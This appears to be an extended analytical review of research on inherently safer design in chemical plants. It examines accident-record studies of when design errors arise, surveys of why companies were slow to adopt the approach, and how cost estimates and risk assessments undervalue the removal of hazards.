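A company can use an index to compare only the routes it has thought of, so the HSE study that Mansfield and Cassidy describe developed prompts for generating alternatives as well as a score. Chemists choosing a route ask whether they could start from natural or recycled materials, use a biological or electrical process, change the solvent, or work with solids instead of liquids. Later, engineers divide the process into basic operations and write down the purpose of each. They apply one list of guide words to find other ways of doing the same job and a second list to question the timing, order and conditions.

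The study also proposed a "plant friendliness index", whose formula Lawrence reports. The formula adds a factor for harm to people and a factor for harm to the environment, then multiplies the sum by factors for the operating conditions and for the complexity of the process and its controls. Multiplying avoids an oddity of the Loughborough index, which gives a hot, high-pressure reaction the same points for its conditions whether the materials are deadly or almost harmless. Mansfield published only an outline, so it is hard to say how well the formula worked.

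The INSIDE project took up this work in August 1994, with funding from the European Commission and partners in several countries. Its three phases were a review of current practice, the development of tools, and trials in companies. For the review, Mansfield and colleagues went through more than 100 publications and found checklists, "what if" reviews and several indices, but little sign that anyone had applied them in practice. Project members planned to start building the tools in the summer of 1995.

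Heikkilä's index has more parts than Edwards and Lawrence's. It includes the heat of the reactions, corrosion, dangerous combinations of chemicals and the safety of the equipment, which she scored partly from accident statistics. She also scored the arrangement of the process by comparing it with a database of good and bad designs. She used the index in a computer search that repeatedly alters and combines designs and keeps the ones with better scores. The search can find arrangements that engineers overlook, but it will also favor designs that get good scores only because of mistakes in the index's weights.

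In *Inherent Safety Process Assessment in the Initial Phase of the Chemical Design*, Sarkheil, Tavakoli and Rezvani (2016) applied an index with nearly the same parts to a process for making acetic acid. The total score was 29 and the distillation section scored 19, and they judged distillation safer than the reaction section. This kind of result can help a company that has already chosen its route decide where in the plant to look for improvements, but it doesn't show whether another route to acetic acid would be better.

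In *Incorporating inherent safety during the conceptual process design stage*, Park, Xu and colleagues (2020) reviewed 73 inherent safety tools. They classed 22 as hazard-based, 33 as risk-based, and 18 as ways to find the design with the best cost. Risk-based tools also consider how likely an accident is, which answers one criticism of Lawrence's scores but usually requires more detail about the equipment. Park and colleagues also noted that most of this literature was written for safety engineers rather than process engineers.

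## What accident records show about when design errors are made

Lawrence could check his scores only against engineers' opinions. Accident reports are a firmer check, because something did go wrong at every plant they describe. *Design as a contributor to chemical process accidents* (Kidam and Hurme, 2012) estimates when designers make the errors that later contribute to accidents, using 284 cases from the Failure Knowledge Database, a Japanese collection of reports on major accidents around the world.

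Each accident involved one of six types of equipment: piping, reactors, storage tanks, process vessels, heat transfer equipment, or separation equipment such as distillation columns. Kletz had complained that most accident reports are incomplete or poorly written. Kidam and Hurme chose this database because most of its reports contain technical details, such as flow diagrams and plant layouts, that helped them work out the designers' decisions.

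### What counts as a design error

Kidam and Hurme took their definition of a design error from a 1975 report by J. R. Taylor, published by the Risø National Laboratory in Denmark. Taylor held that a design error has occurred if the design or the operating procedures change after an incident. They therefore counted an error whenever an accident report recommended changing the process or the procedures written for it. They left out recommendations about human and organisational failures.

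Under this definition, a designer can make an error without breaking any rule. Suppose the vapour in a solvent tank explodes, and the investigators recommend a nitrogen blanket, which fills the space above the liquid with a gas that will not burn. The lack of a blanket then counts as a design error, even if few companies used one when the tank was built.

By this measure, 224 of the 284 accidents (79%) involved at least one design error. Most of these involved several, and the 224 accidents together had 526 errors, an average of 2.35 each. About 59% of the changes were to equipment or the process, such as a different layout or a more resistant material. The other 41% were to settings, documents, manuals and emergency plans.

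Two earlier studies, one of them by HSE, found that design contributed to about 70% of accidents, with 1.3 or 1.4 errors per case. Kidam and Hurme think they found more because they looked in more detail, and because equipment accidents may involve design errors more often than other accidents do. Older studies put the share at 25% on average. In the 1970s many designers refused to accept the term "design error", and some companies blamed bad weather for accidents that Kidam and Hurme would blame on a designer who had not allowed for it. The percentage depends a good deal on what analysts count as an error and how closely they look.

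### The counts by stage

Designers often make a decision provisionally and settle it later. Kidam and Hurme assigned each error to the stage at which the designers made the final decision. They also sorted the errors into 11 categories, such as layout, construction material and process conditions. The last column of the table shows the number of errors at each stage divided by the number of categories that occur there.

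| Stage | Errors | Share of all errors | Categories that occur | Errors per category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 26 | 5% | 2 | 13 |
| Preliminary engineering | 116 | 22% | 5 | 23 |
| Basic engineering | 170 | 32% | 10 | 17 |
| Detailed engineering | 166 | 32% | 10 | 17 |
| Construction and start-up | 26 | 5% | 3 | 9 |
| Operation | 22 | 4% | 7 | 3 |

(The paper's text also gives 29% for detailed engineering, but 166 out of 526 is 32%.)

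The concept stage (the first two rows) accounts for 142 errors, or 27%. Basic and detailed engineering account for 64%. So most of the errors came after the company had fixed the route and the flowsheet. This looks like evidence against the claim that the early stages matter most.

However, the claim is about opportunities to remove a hazard, while the table counts mistakes. If a company chooses a route that needs a toxic gas, and years later a badly supported pipe breaks and releases the gas, the table counts the pipe support as an error in detailed engineering. It includes the choice of route only if the investigators recommended changing it.

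Kidam and Hurme argue instead that designers make a few large decisions about the route and operating conditions in research and development, then many more decisions during engineering. Most of these later decisions are less fundamental, but their number gives designers more chances to make errors. For this reason, Kidam and Hurme also looked at the average number of errors per category, which peaks at 23 in preliminary engineering. They conclude that companies should pay more attention to the early decisions about chemicals, reactions and process conditions.

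The peak is weaker evidence than it looks, because it depends on how the researchers categorized the errors. Of the 116 errors in preliminary engineering, 109 fall into two categories: process conditions, and reactivity or incompatibility (chemicals that react when they should not). If the researchers had split each of these in two, the average number of errors per category would have dropped to 16.6, the same as for detailed engineering. Even with the original categories, research and development has a lower average than either of the main engineering stages.

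Kidam and Hurme also argue that early errors multiply. If chemists get the reaction data wrong, engineers may choose the wrong cooling system and the wrong relief valve. This fits the argument that later choices depend on earlier ones, and it is probably true of some accidents. They could have tested it by checking whether accidents with an early error also had more late errors, but they do not report such a comparison. They also call errors in fundamental choices more severe without comparing the deaths or damage from errors at different stages.

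### How the method places errors in time

The researchers inferred the stage at which each error was made mainly from the category of the error and the type of equipment. Errors in process conditions and reactivity are normally assigned to research and development if they concern a reactor, and to preliminary engineering if they concern anything else. No other kind of error can be assigned to research and development, which partly explains why that stage's share is only 5%. The paper lists overlooked reactivity as a typical problem of research and development, and if all the reactivity errors in preliminary engineering were moved there, the share for research and development would rise to 15%.

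The line between basic and detailed engineering is just as uncertain. The paper's general rule places errors in protection, such as a missing valve or nitrogen blanket, in basic engineering, but its detailed listing places 46 of them in detailed engineering. Counting those 46 under basic engineering would raise its share of the errors to 41% and lower that of detailed engineering to 23%. Neither change affects the split between the concept stage and later stages, so the 27% figure is more reliable than the figures for single stages.

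The choice of categories matters more, because none of the 11 covers a company that held too much of a dangerous material or chose a more hazardous route than it needed to. The sizing category could include a vessel that was too large, but its ten errors are mostly vessels that were too small or parts that did not match. The count therefore leaves out Kletz's question of whether the plant needed the material at all. If the researchers had coded Flixborough from the Court's report, they would probably have entered the bypass as a faulty modification during operation and missed the decision to oxidise cyclohexane.

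Most of the early errors in the records happened because designers didn't know enough. Of the 142 errors at the concept stage, 135 concern reactivity or process conditions, and the most common cause is contamination, where an impurity sets off an unplanned reaction. Collingridge's dilemma is most serious for these hazards. The accidents are good evidence for testing materials and likely impurities in the laboratory, but much weaker evidence for comparing routes, because the researchers didn't record which routes the companies could have chosen.

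The mix of equipment also affects the totals. Piping accounted for 120 of the 526 errors and reactors for 100. Of the piping errors, 81 involved layout or construction material, which designers settle in basic or detailed engineering. If the sample had contained only reactor accidents, about a quarter of the errors would have come from research and development instead of 5%.

There is also no count of the decisions that went well. Suppose, for illustration, that the designers of all these plants made 1,000 decisions in research and development and 20,000 in detailed engineering. The 26 early errors would then be a failure rate of 2.6%, and the 166 later ones a rate of 0.8%. With only 5,000 decisions in detailed engineering, the later rate would be 3.3%, higher than the early rate. The real numbers are unknown, so the records can't show at which stage a designer is most likely to make an error.

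Accident reports also leave out most design errors. Taylor estimated that safety reviews remove 80% to 95% of them, and only a few of the rest cause an accident. According to Kidam and Hurme, a HAZOP typically does not deal with mechanical errors and rarely catches errors in dimensions. Some errors made late in design may therefore be common in accident reports because the usual review misses them, even if designers don't make them especially often.

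Dating errors by the final decision shifts them towards later stages. If engineers sketch a layout in preliminary engineering and settle it in basic engineering, an error in the layout is counted under basic engineering, although they could have avoided it at either stage. Tan and colleagues used nearly the opposite rule, dating each aircraft defect by the stage where it began. This difference explains part of the disagreement between the two studies about early decisions.

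### Haastrup's lower figures for the early stages

Kidam and Hurme compare their results with a 1984 report by P. Haastrup, also published by Risø. Haastrup attributed 3% of errors to modifications of operating plants, against 4% in the later study. He attributed 32% to the stage at which engineers draw the piping and instrumentation diagrams, which matches the later figure for basic engineering. But he attributed a much larger share to detailed design than Kidam and Hurme did, a much smaller share to work on the flowsheet than they did to preliminary engineering, and none to research and development.

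Kidam and Hurme suggest that the gap comes from how each study classified errors. Their example is a runaway reaction, which heats itself faster than the plant can cool it. Haastrup sorted errors by design task and may have recorded such an accident as a mistake in specifying the reactor, while Kidam and Hurme would record it as a failure to analyse the chemistry. Both descriptions can be true of the same accident. If chemists never discover that a mixture decomposes at 150°C, engineers will specify a reactor without enough cooling or a large enough relief valve. An analyst looking for what was wrong with the equipment will date the error to the specification, unless they also ask why the equipment was wrong and trace the error back to the earlier laboratory work.

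This explanation is plausible, but Kidam and Hurme did not test it by coding the same accidents both ways, and the plants and periods also differed. If they are right, an analyst can move an error to an earlier stage by asking "why" once more. Someone who kept asking could trace almost any accident back to the decision to make the product, so nobody can tell from the records what share of errors belongs to the early stages.

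### Using accidents to time safety reviews

Kidam and Hurme turned their counts into a list of what designers should check at each stage. Process conditions and reactivity get the highest priority in the concept stage, construction materials get average priority in basic engineering, and layout gets above-average priority in detailed engineering. Even if the percentages are rough, the list is useful because designers can use it to focus a short review on mistakes that have caused accidents before.

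Four years later, Kidam, Sahak and colleagues (2016) developed the idea into a full review procedure in *Inherently safer design review and their timing during chemical process development and design*. They found the existing guidelines for inherently safer design reviews too general, with no detailed criteria or advice on when best to apply them. They used major accidents from the Japanese database and the US Chemical Safety Board to write criteria for each design phase, and they timed each review to coincide with the decisions it was meant to inform.

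The timing of these reviews follows the usual order of design work, and their questions come from the accidents. The 2016 study therefore adds little independent evidence that early reviews prevent more accidents. Such evidence would require comparing projects that held the reviews early with similar projects that did not.

### What investigators recommend afterwards

Accident investigators also decide what should change, and their choices are relevant to how widely engineers have adopted inherently safer design. In *An analysis of CSB investigation reports concerning the hierarchy of controls*, Amyotte, Macdonald and Khan (2011) reviewed 63 reports, studies and bulletins from the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents. They found over 200 examples of safety measures and classed 36% as inherently safer, 8% as passive, 14% as active and 42%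 as procedural. The inherently safer examples were split almost evenly among minimising, substituting, moderating and simplifying.

*CSB Investigation Reports and the Hierarchy of Controls* (Amyotte and Khan, 2018) repeated the exercise with 25 reports from December 2009 to May 2016, and procedural measures were again the most common. *Inherently Safer Design Protocol for Process Hazard Analysis* (Rayner Brown, 2020), a thesis from Amyotte's university, gives the share of inherently safer measures in the 2018 analysis as 19%.

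The fall from 36% to 19% is poor evidence that investigators were losing interest in removing hazards. With only 25 reports, a few accidents that mainly called for better procedures could lower the share considerably, and Amyotte and Khan report that the Board had increasingly recognised the value of inherent safety.

Rayner Brown describes both percentages as shares of the Board's recommendations, but the two original studies counted "examples". The Board addresses each formal recommendation to a specific recipient, such as a company, a regulator or a trade union, and tracks it until Board members vote to close it. An example in a report may be a safety measure the Board never formally recommended. The percentages therefore better reflect which measures the reports discuss than which ones the Board recommended.

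"Inherently safer" also has a broad meaning in this literature. Rayner Brown counts a change to corrosion-resistant steel as substitution, as in her account of the pipe that ruptured at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, in 2012. Better steel makes a leak less likely, but the pipe still carries the same flammable liquid, so in Hendershot's terms this is a second-order change. If many of the examples are like this, the share that removed or reduced the main hazard is well below 36%.

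*Process Safety Enhancement in Chemical Plant Design by Exploiting Accident Knowledge* (Kidam, 2012) reports similar results from 364 accidents in the Japanese database. The corrective actions were procedural in 53% of cases and inherently safer in 18%, and the inherently safer ones mostly made equipment more tolerant of errors or moderated the conditions. Investigators usually deal with existing plants, so we would expect them to prefer procedures if hazards are hard to remove late, though habit would produce the same pattern.

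The preference also affects the counts by stage. Kidam and Hurme recorded an error only where a report recommended a change, so they would have missed a poor early choice of chemical or inventory if the investigators did not suggest changing it. The true share of accidents that a different early choice would have prevented could be well above 27%.

Hussin, Kidam and colleagues (2017), in *Suitability Analysis of Corrective Actions to Prevent Major Chemical Process Accidents*, assessed 2,014 actions recommended after 468 accidents in five American, European and Japanese databases, and judged 46% of them unsuitable. Their scoring table gives an inherently safer change the highest marks for correcting a design error and a new procedure the lowest. But they also count a procedure that does not fit the job as a design error, so if investigators find one and recommend a better procedure, the recommendation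 scores as unsuitable.

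## Surveys of why companies did not adopt inherently safer design

Accident reports rarely explain why a company chose its design. Researchers have tried to find out by surveying the people who design and run plants, beginning with a study HSE funded in the early 1990s. The samples are small, and the people who replied often worked in safety, so the figures are rough.

HSE commissioned its study because inherent safety had been well known for years but had few recognised examples in chemical plants. Mansfield and Cassidy report that the researchers searched the published literature and interviewed a selection of chemical and nuclear companies, but do not say how many. Only a few of the companies' design procedures mentioned inherent safety. Many safety studies started only at the detailed design stage, and those done earlier tended to look for ways to control hazards rather than avoid them.

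Only safety specialists seemed to know Kletz's ideas. Senior managers, designers and chemists generally did not, although they had the most opportunity to use them. Some of the specialists had tried to bring inherent safety into design work but had run into problems.

Mansfield and Cassidy also wondered why companies had adopted HAZOP and quantitative risk assessment, which engineers were developing in the same period, but not inherent safety. They suggested that the first two are activities as well as ideas. A manager can schedule a HAZOP, assign people to it and estimate its cost, which is hard to do with a concept, so their project went on to develop tools for inherent safety.

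If companies mainly lacked knowledge and tools, a firm given both should have started choosing safer designs. A European project soon came close to testing this.

### Trials in Dutch and Greek plants

*The Feasibility of Encouraging Inherently Safer Production in Industrial Firms* (Zwetsloot and Ashford, 2002) describes four pilot projects that researchers from the Dutch institute TNO and the Greek consultancy Ergonomia worked on with three companies in 1997 and 1998. Three of the projects concerned existing plants, and the fourth concerned a plant that was still being designed. The researchers looked for places where a safer process would help, searched for alternatives, roughly estimated the costs and made recommendations to managers.

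The companies carried out 25% of the options during the project. Most options would have paid for themselves in less than two years, so cost alone does not explain the low figure. However, the researchers checked progress only six to twelve months after identifying the options, when some approved changes were still under way. The options also included some conventional safety measures. The share of inherently safer options that the companies eventually carried out could therefore be higher or lower than 25%.

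One pilot took place at the Dutch steelmaker Hoogovens, in a plant that recovered the hydrochloric acid used to clean steel. The plant had frequent breakdowns and releases of acid mist and dust. Engineers, operators and maintenance staff suggested solutions at a workshop, and the maintenance manager approved eight of the nine resulting plans. The only option that would not have paid for itself within two years was replacing the chemical process, which was also the most fundamental change. Thirteen of the plant's 14 environmental incidents in 1997 happened in the first half of the year, before the staff became involved. The researchers credit the workshop, which helped people understand the plant better, but they had no similar plant for comparison. The improvement also came before the plant had made the changes, so it does not show that inherently safer equipment reduced the incidents.

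The Greek projects were at ELAIS, a maker of edible oils in the Unilever group. Top managers welcomed the researchers, but line managers and workers at the existing plant took the attitude "if it isn't broken, don't fix it". The company kept pressing for cheap add-on measures. It also planned to close one hazardous unit within two years, so nobody wanted to redesign it.

The fourth project was the most relevant to timing. ELAIS was planning a new refinery that would clean the oil with a flammable solvent. The researchers recommended distillation under high vacuum, a common method that needs no solvent. The people responsible for building the plant had opposed the project from the start and withheld information because the design was proprietary. When the government approved its share of the funding about a year later, ELAIS rejected the suggested changes, "citing financial reasons". The researchers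 had estimated that the changes were affordable, and they suspected that the company was simply reluctant.

*Encouraging Inherently Safer Production in European Firms* (Ashford and Zwetsloot, 1999), an earlier paper about the pilots, lists an early stage in a plant's life among the factors that seemed to help companies *adopt* safer options. The 2002 paper gives almost the same list but concludes that these factors helped people *identify* options. The later wording fits the cases better, because the researchers found fundamental alternatives for the new refinery but the company adopted none.

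A company's resistance may also depend on which part of its process has to change. Ashford and Zwetsloot give the example of a firm that casts metal screws, plates them and cleans them with a solvent. The firm might easily switch to a safer cleaner. It would be more nervous about changing the plating, because that could alter the look of the product, and it would resist changing the casting most of all. The early choices that remove the largest hazards often concern the main production step, which in this example is casting. A firm that has not yet built anything should find these choices easier, but it may still prefer a process it knows will work.

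The pilots can't show whether the design stage itself made adoption harder at ELAIS, because the researchers also worked differently in Greece. In the Netherlands they involved staff in finding solutions, while in Greece they brought solutions to the company as outside experts. Staff who were only given ideas tended to dislike them. Zwetsloot and Ashford also had to work hard to persuade companies to take part, so the firms that agreed were probably more open to change than most.

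### The 2002 survey

J. P. Gupta and David Edwards published the best-known survey in 2002. Edwards reports that they received 63 replies from 11 countries, of which 36 came from people in industry, 24 from academics and 3 from regulators. All the respondents had heard of inherent safety, which Edwards calls an improvement on Kletz's last estimate of 70%. But the survey went to safety practitioners, the group that already knew about the idea in the HSE interviews, so it can't show whether managers and chemists had learned about it since.

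Seventy percent of respondents claimed to have used inherently safer design, to varying degrees. This surprised Edwards, who knew only 15 of them as enthusiasts. If the 70% refers to all 63 replies, about 44 people claimed to have used it, but only 36 respondents worked in industry. At least eight of the users must then have been academics or regulators, whose "use" may have meant research or advice. The survey also covered individuals, and a person who has used the approach once may work for a company that seldom does.

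Three-quarters of the respondents were unfamiliar with safety indices, and most of the academics and research organisations thought indices had had little impact on industry. Edwards says this is partly because companies have not tried out most of the published tools.

The survey also asked people who knew about inherently safer design why they did not use it. Edwards sorted their answers into three groups.

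| Reason for not using it | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Not convinced of the benefits, including cost, or prefer traditional methods ("conservatism") | 25 | 64% |
| Safe enough already, or no legal requirement | 7 | 18% |
| No suitable methods | 7 | 18% |

These 39 answers are hard to reconcile with the claim that 70% of respondents used the approach, which leaves only about 19 who did not. Either some people gave several reasons, or people who had used it on one project explained why they had not used it on others, so the table counts reasons rather than companies.

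Edwards concluded that conservatism in the industry had increased from 50% to 64%. He got the 50% from hurdles to adoption that Kletz reported in 1996. He adjusted Kletz's numbers to allow for greater awareness, which gave 29% for conservatism in design and management and 21% for cost and time pressure, and added the two. He doesn't show the adjustment, but dividing 20% and 15% by 0.7, Kletz's figure for awareness, would give the same rounded results, so the original total may have been only 35%.

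Even if the 50% is right, the increase is too small to be reliable. If the 39 answers were a random sample, the true share in 2002 could be from about 49% to 79%, a range that includes the earlier figure. The real uncertainty is larger, since the sample was not random and some people probably gave more than one answer. The categories also changed. Kletz's second figure was for pressure on projects, which can leave engineers no time to look for alternatives even if they are not conservative. Edwards's group includes people who doubted that the benefits were worth the cost.

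Edwards reports that the reason people gave most often was the lack of a regulatory requirement. That reason is in a group with only seven answers, so no single reason can have had more than seven. The 25 answers under conservatism must therefore combine at least four different reasons, and conservatism comes first partly because Edwards put more reasons into it.

Some respondents cited the lack of a legal requirement. Edwards argues that inherently safer plants usually cost less to build and run, and a company that believed this would not need a law to make it choose one. These respondents probably expected to pay more, or thought the saving was too small to bother with. Edwards adds that regulations and official guidance often recommended inherent safety, but regulators did not enforce the recommendation.

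### What practitioners said about their own work

One survey respondent said he would have to convince the managers, make the changes with reluctant staff, and then risk his job if the results were disappointing. If he succeeded, the managers would take the credit; "otherwise my neck will be on the block".

This man might have preferred the safer design and still had good reasons not to propose it, because he would bear much of the risk and receive little of the benefit. In that case he was not being conservative, and education would not persuade him to propose it, though a promise from his managers to share the blame might. Ashford and Zwetsloot describe a similar problem one level higher, where a manager avoids a change that costs money now and brings benefits only after the manager has retired or changed jobs.

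Stanley Grossel was willing to speak up, but he joined each project too late, and his managers told him a hazardous process could no longer be changed. He therefore wanted universities to teach inherently safer design to chemists as well as engineers, and thought raising awareness among chemists was the priority. Edwards agrees that chemists are important. He says they look for a workable route as quickly as possible and assume engineers will deal with safety later. They also tend to assume that the plant will use stirred batch reactors, which resemble the beakers in their laboratories. For the same output, such reactors often hold many times more material than continuous ones.

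Edwards also reports that some people in the industry thought companies kept to familiar designs mainly because an unfamiliar one might delay a new product. Drug makers have a particularly strong reason to keep to them. They need small quantities quickly for clinical trials, so they make them in standard equipment. Regulatory approval then covers the production process as well as the drug, and the company scales up the process it used for the trials so that it can start selling before its patent runs out. A safer process would have to be ready before the company knew whether the drug worked.

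Time pressure can have the same effect on an existing plant. Edwards describes a contract manufacturer that had a fire and a large chlorine release. It could have installed equipment to make chlorine on site as needed, which would have removed the large storage tank. But rebuilding the old tank and evaporator was faster, and the company did that to avoid losing customers during a longer shutdown.

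These accounts come from people who noticed an obstacle and wanted others to know about it. An engineer who never thought of an alternative would have had no obstacle to report, so the accounts probably understate how often lack of awareness was the cause.

### Later surveys and accounts

By the 2010s companies no longer lacked tools for inherently safer design, and Park and colleagues later counted 73 of them. Yet Ellis, who wrote guidance that the UK Energy Institute published in 2014, still finds in *Making Facilities Safer by Design* that structured reviews of inherent safety had not gained the same acceptance as HAZOP. He suggests that design teams may not know the subject, may lack suitable tools, or may see little room for improvement when they buy a licensed or standardised design. He bases this on professional experience, not a survey.

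Edwards, Foster and colleagues, at the design consultancy Granherne, wrote in *Inherent Safety* (2015) that inherently safer design was still not common practice. They blamed the industry's conservatism and its aversion to commercial risk, which they saw most often in projects' attention to cost and schedule. They also quoted a 2012 review that found much research on methods for assessing inherent safety but relatively little on how practising engineers could fit those methods into their work.

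This suggests that Mansfield and Cassidy were partly right about HAZOP. Inherent safety did need an activity that managers could plan, but publishing tools did not make companies use them. Granherne responded by holding a workshop early in each project, with the lead engineers present and someone responsible for each resulting action. The consultancy sells conceptual design, so its engineers are there when the large decisions are made. An engineer who joins at detailed design could hold the same workshop but would be able to change far less.

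Rayner Brown surveyed industrial organisations for her 2020 thesis at Dalhousie University in Canada and published answers from seven of them. Two were in chemicals, two were in oil and gas, and the others were a consultancy, a manufacturer and an agricultural commodity business. The agricultural business had no comments on inherently safer design. Of the other six, two had a procedure for considering it, and one of them described some of its evaluations as very superficial. Seven organisations are too few to estimate how common any practice or barrier is, but their answers explain some of the barriers better than percentages would.

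One of the two oil and gas respondents pointed out that the contractors who design and build a plant often hand it over and move on, while the company that runs it deals with the hazard for decades. The other wrote that the inherently safer option "is not usually the lowest cost option", which contradicts what Edwards and Kletz believed. This respondent may have been comparing only construction costs. A vessel strong enough to need no relief system, for example, costs more to buy but less to maintain. But some safer designs may cost more overall, as Ellis accepts.

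The manufacturer worked in aerospace, where customers' quality standards specify approved chemical processes. Replacing a hazardous chemical there would require a new approval as well as a new process. Respondents also mentioned existing facilities, a lack of knowledge and tight schedules as barriers. Rayner Brown notes that some of the barriers match those in a 2018 study of Iranian industry by Jafari and colleagues.

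The same few obstacles have come up in surveys since the early 1990s, in different countries and industries, so they are unlikely to be an artifact of any one survey. The surveys are weaker evidence about which obstacle matters most, because each researcher worded the questions and grouped the answers differently, and several of the researchers were already promoting inherently safer design.

### Slow adoption or unreported adoption

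According to Edwards, most commentators agreed that companies either had not widely adopted inherently safer design or had not reported it as such. Companies have reasons not to report it. Edwards found no published case with figures for the money or time that an inherently safer design had saved, which he attributed to commercial confidentiality. He also thought that a company that advertised one safer plant might face demands to rebuild its others.

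Some companies also adopted inherently safer designs without thinking of them that way. Makers of bulk chemicals moved to continuous reactors because these gave better yields and, often, also held less material. Mansfield and Cassidy thought that most existing examples had probably come from economic pressure or earlier safety problems. One chemical company that Rayner Brown studied said it often included inherently safer features, depending on the project engineer, but it had no procedure for doing so, and a search for companies with a formal policy would miss it.

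Other indirect measures have the same weakness. Edwards thought that few British firms had adopted green chemistry, a related movement to design products and processes without hazardous substances. Part of the evidence was that only ten had applied for a national award in 2003. The equivalent American award had 72 nominations in 1996, in an industry about five times as large. The difference is small relative to the size of the industry, and either number could reflect how well known the award was.

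The dispute is easier to settle if adoption means a routine search for alternatives before the process route is fixed. Such a search shows up in procedures and schedules, which interviewers can ask about even if the company keeps the resulting design secret. The HSE interviews found few of these searches, the later European interviews found few safety specialists in early development, and Ellis and most of Rayner Brown's respondents described much the same situation. There is therefore fairly good evidence that companies were slow to adopt the practice, though it comes mostly from Europe and North America. None of these studies inspected a representative sample of plants, so inherently safer features themselves could be considerably more common than the published examples suggest.

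### The view that conventional plants were safe enough

Only seven answers in the 2002 survey fell into the group that included "we are safe enough", but Edwards took this view seriously. He accepted that safety in the chemical industry was adequate by the usual measures. Its fatal accident rate was well below that of construction, and he wrote that no major industrial accident in Britain had killed anyone off-site since the mid-1950s. He understood why managers with limited money and staff would not spend them on a problem that their existing protection seemed to have solved.

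The record is less reassuring than it looks. Flixborough fits the claim about deaths outside the site, but the explosion damaged many houses nearby. The claim covers only Britain, and the gas at Bhopal killed thousands of people who lived near the plant. Fatal accident rates mostly reflect frequent accidents that kill one or two people, such as falls, and a company can reduce those for years without changing the chance of a large explosion. Edwards, Foster and colleagues quote the accident researcher Andrew Hopkins's warning that 20 years without a catastrophe does not guarantee there won't be one tomorrow.

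But a good record still has some value. If several independent safeguards make a disaster very unlikely, removing the hazard as well prevents fewer expected deaths, and a company could reasonably spend the money elsewhere. However, it is hard to know whether the safeguards are that good. Ashford and Zwetsloot compare safety with pollution, where a factory can measure its waste every month, pays to dispose of it, and has a lower bill when a cleaner process starts up. Removing a major hazard usually does not change a plant's accident record, because the accident had not happened before either.

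## How cost estimates and risk assessments undervalue a removed hazard

A company that thinks its plants are safe enough might still choose an inherently safer design if it looked cheaper, or if the company got credit for it in a risk assessment. Both the costs and the risks have to be estimated before the plant is built. Edwards argues that the usual cost estimates hide the savings. The usual risk calculations can also undervalue a design that makes an accident smaller but no less likely.

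### Factored cost estimates

At the start of a project there are no parts to price, so estimators take the costs of existing plants and scale them to the new plant's capacity, temperature and pressure. Later they price each main item, such as a reactor or a column, and multiply the price by a factor that covers the pipes, instruments and supports around it. Even after the company has approved the plant and suppliers have quoted for the main equipment, estimators use factors for the rest. These factors come from plants with the normal amount of add-on protection. An inherently safer plant needs less of it, so the usual factors are probably too high.

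The table gives an invented example, in any unit of money. Both plants earn 12 a year before maintenance and insurance, which cost 5% of the capital each year.

| | Conventional plant | Safer plant, usual factor | Safer plant, usual factor and 20% for novelty | Safer plant, true factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main equipment | 10 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Factor | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Capital cost | 50 | 45 | 54 | 36 |
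| Maintenance and insurance, per year | 2.5 | 2.25 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| Yearly return on capital | 19% | 22% | 17% | 28% |

With the usual factor, the safer plant seems to save 5 when it would really save 14. Edwards writes that estimates of this kind will show no advantage at all, but that holds only if the main equipment costs the same for both plants. In the example, the safer plant looks more expensive only when the estimator, who does not trust an unfamiliar design, adds 20% for novelty. That allowance would not have made it look more expensive by itself, since adding 20% to its real cost of 36 gives about 43, still well below the conventional plant's 50.

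Overestimating the capital cost also inflates the estimated running costs, because estimators usually calculate maintenance and insurance as a fraction of the capital cost. Managers who choose by return on capital then see a return of 17% instead of 28%.

Some safer designs need more expensive equipment, and the usual factor puts these at a greater disadvantage. Edwards and colleagues describe vessels and pipes strong enough for the highest pressure they could ever meet. These cost and weigh more, but they need no heavy relief valves. If the stronger equipment costs 12 instead of 10, the usual factor of 5 gives a plant cost of 60, compared with 50 for the conventional plant, even without an allowance for novelty. With a true factor of 4, the safer plant would cost 48, slightly less than the conventional one.

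The usual factor is sometimes right. Edwards mentions older regulations that require a relief valve even on a vessel that can withstand any foreseeable pressure. A company bound by such a rule still has to buy the valve, maintain it, and pipe away whatever it releases.

An experienced estimator could choose a lower factor for a simpler plant, but according to Edwards, estimators rarely have the budget for the extra work and don't want to recommend a novel plant that might not work. He does not compare any estimates with the plants' final costs, so his paper doesn't show how large the bias is. If he is right, inherently safer plants should cost less than estimated more often than conventional plants do, and companies that have built both have the records to check.

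### Early budgets and the price of delay

A better estimate costs money at the stage when companies spend least. They spend little then because they may never build the plant, as in the earlier example of a company that builds one in four of the plants it studies. Edwards wants more people, time and money at the start, and expects projects to recover the expense later because a plant with fewer hazards needs less work on the detailed design of its control systems. One practitioner told him that projects with more resources at the start finish sooner and cost less, and that an organisation that benchmarks projects had confirmed this. Edwards names neither the practitioner nor the organisation, so the claim is hard to check.

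Edwards reports that firms also expected any capital they spent to pay for itself within a year. A safer design that costs an extra 1 million and saves 600,000 a year would fail that test, even though it pays for itself in 20 months and goes on saving money for decades. Most of the options that Zwetsloot and Ashford identified in Dutch and Greek firms would have paid for themselves within two years, so a company with a one-year test could have turned many of them down even if it was open to new technology.

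The cost of delaying a new product can be larger than any saving in production. Makers of fine chemicals produce them in small amounts, sell them for what they do, and have high profit margins, and they want to sell before competitors catch up. Suppose a product earns 3 million a month and a safer process would save 1 million a year for ten years. If the safer process takes four more months to develop, and the company never recovers those sales because of competitors or the end of a patent, the delay loses it 12 million, which is more than the 10 million the process would save.

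Drug makers face this trade-off earlier than most because their regulatory approval covers the process as well as the drug. Edwards cites no regulation for this, and he probably means that a company needs a new approval to change the process, not that it can never change it. Either way, switching gets much more expensive during the clinical trials, so a company that waits until the concept stage of the full-scale plant to look for a safer route is already late.

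### Layer of protection analysis

Layer of protection analysis, or LOPA, is a quick way to decide whether a plant has enough safeguards. An analyst takes one possible accident from the HAZOP and estimates how often the failure that starts it will happen. The analyst multiplies this frequency by each independent safeguard's chance of failing, then compares the result with the company's limit for accidents of that severity. If the result is above the limit, the company needs another safeguard or a better one. Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), in *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA*, estimate that companies have probably carried out several million of these analyses. Bridges and Dowell helped devise the method in the 1990s.

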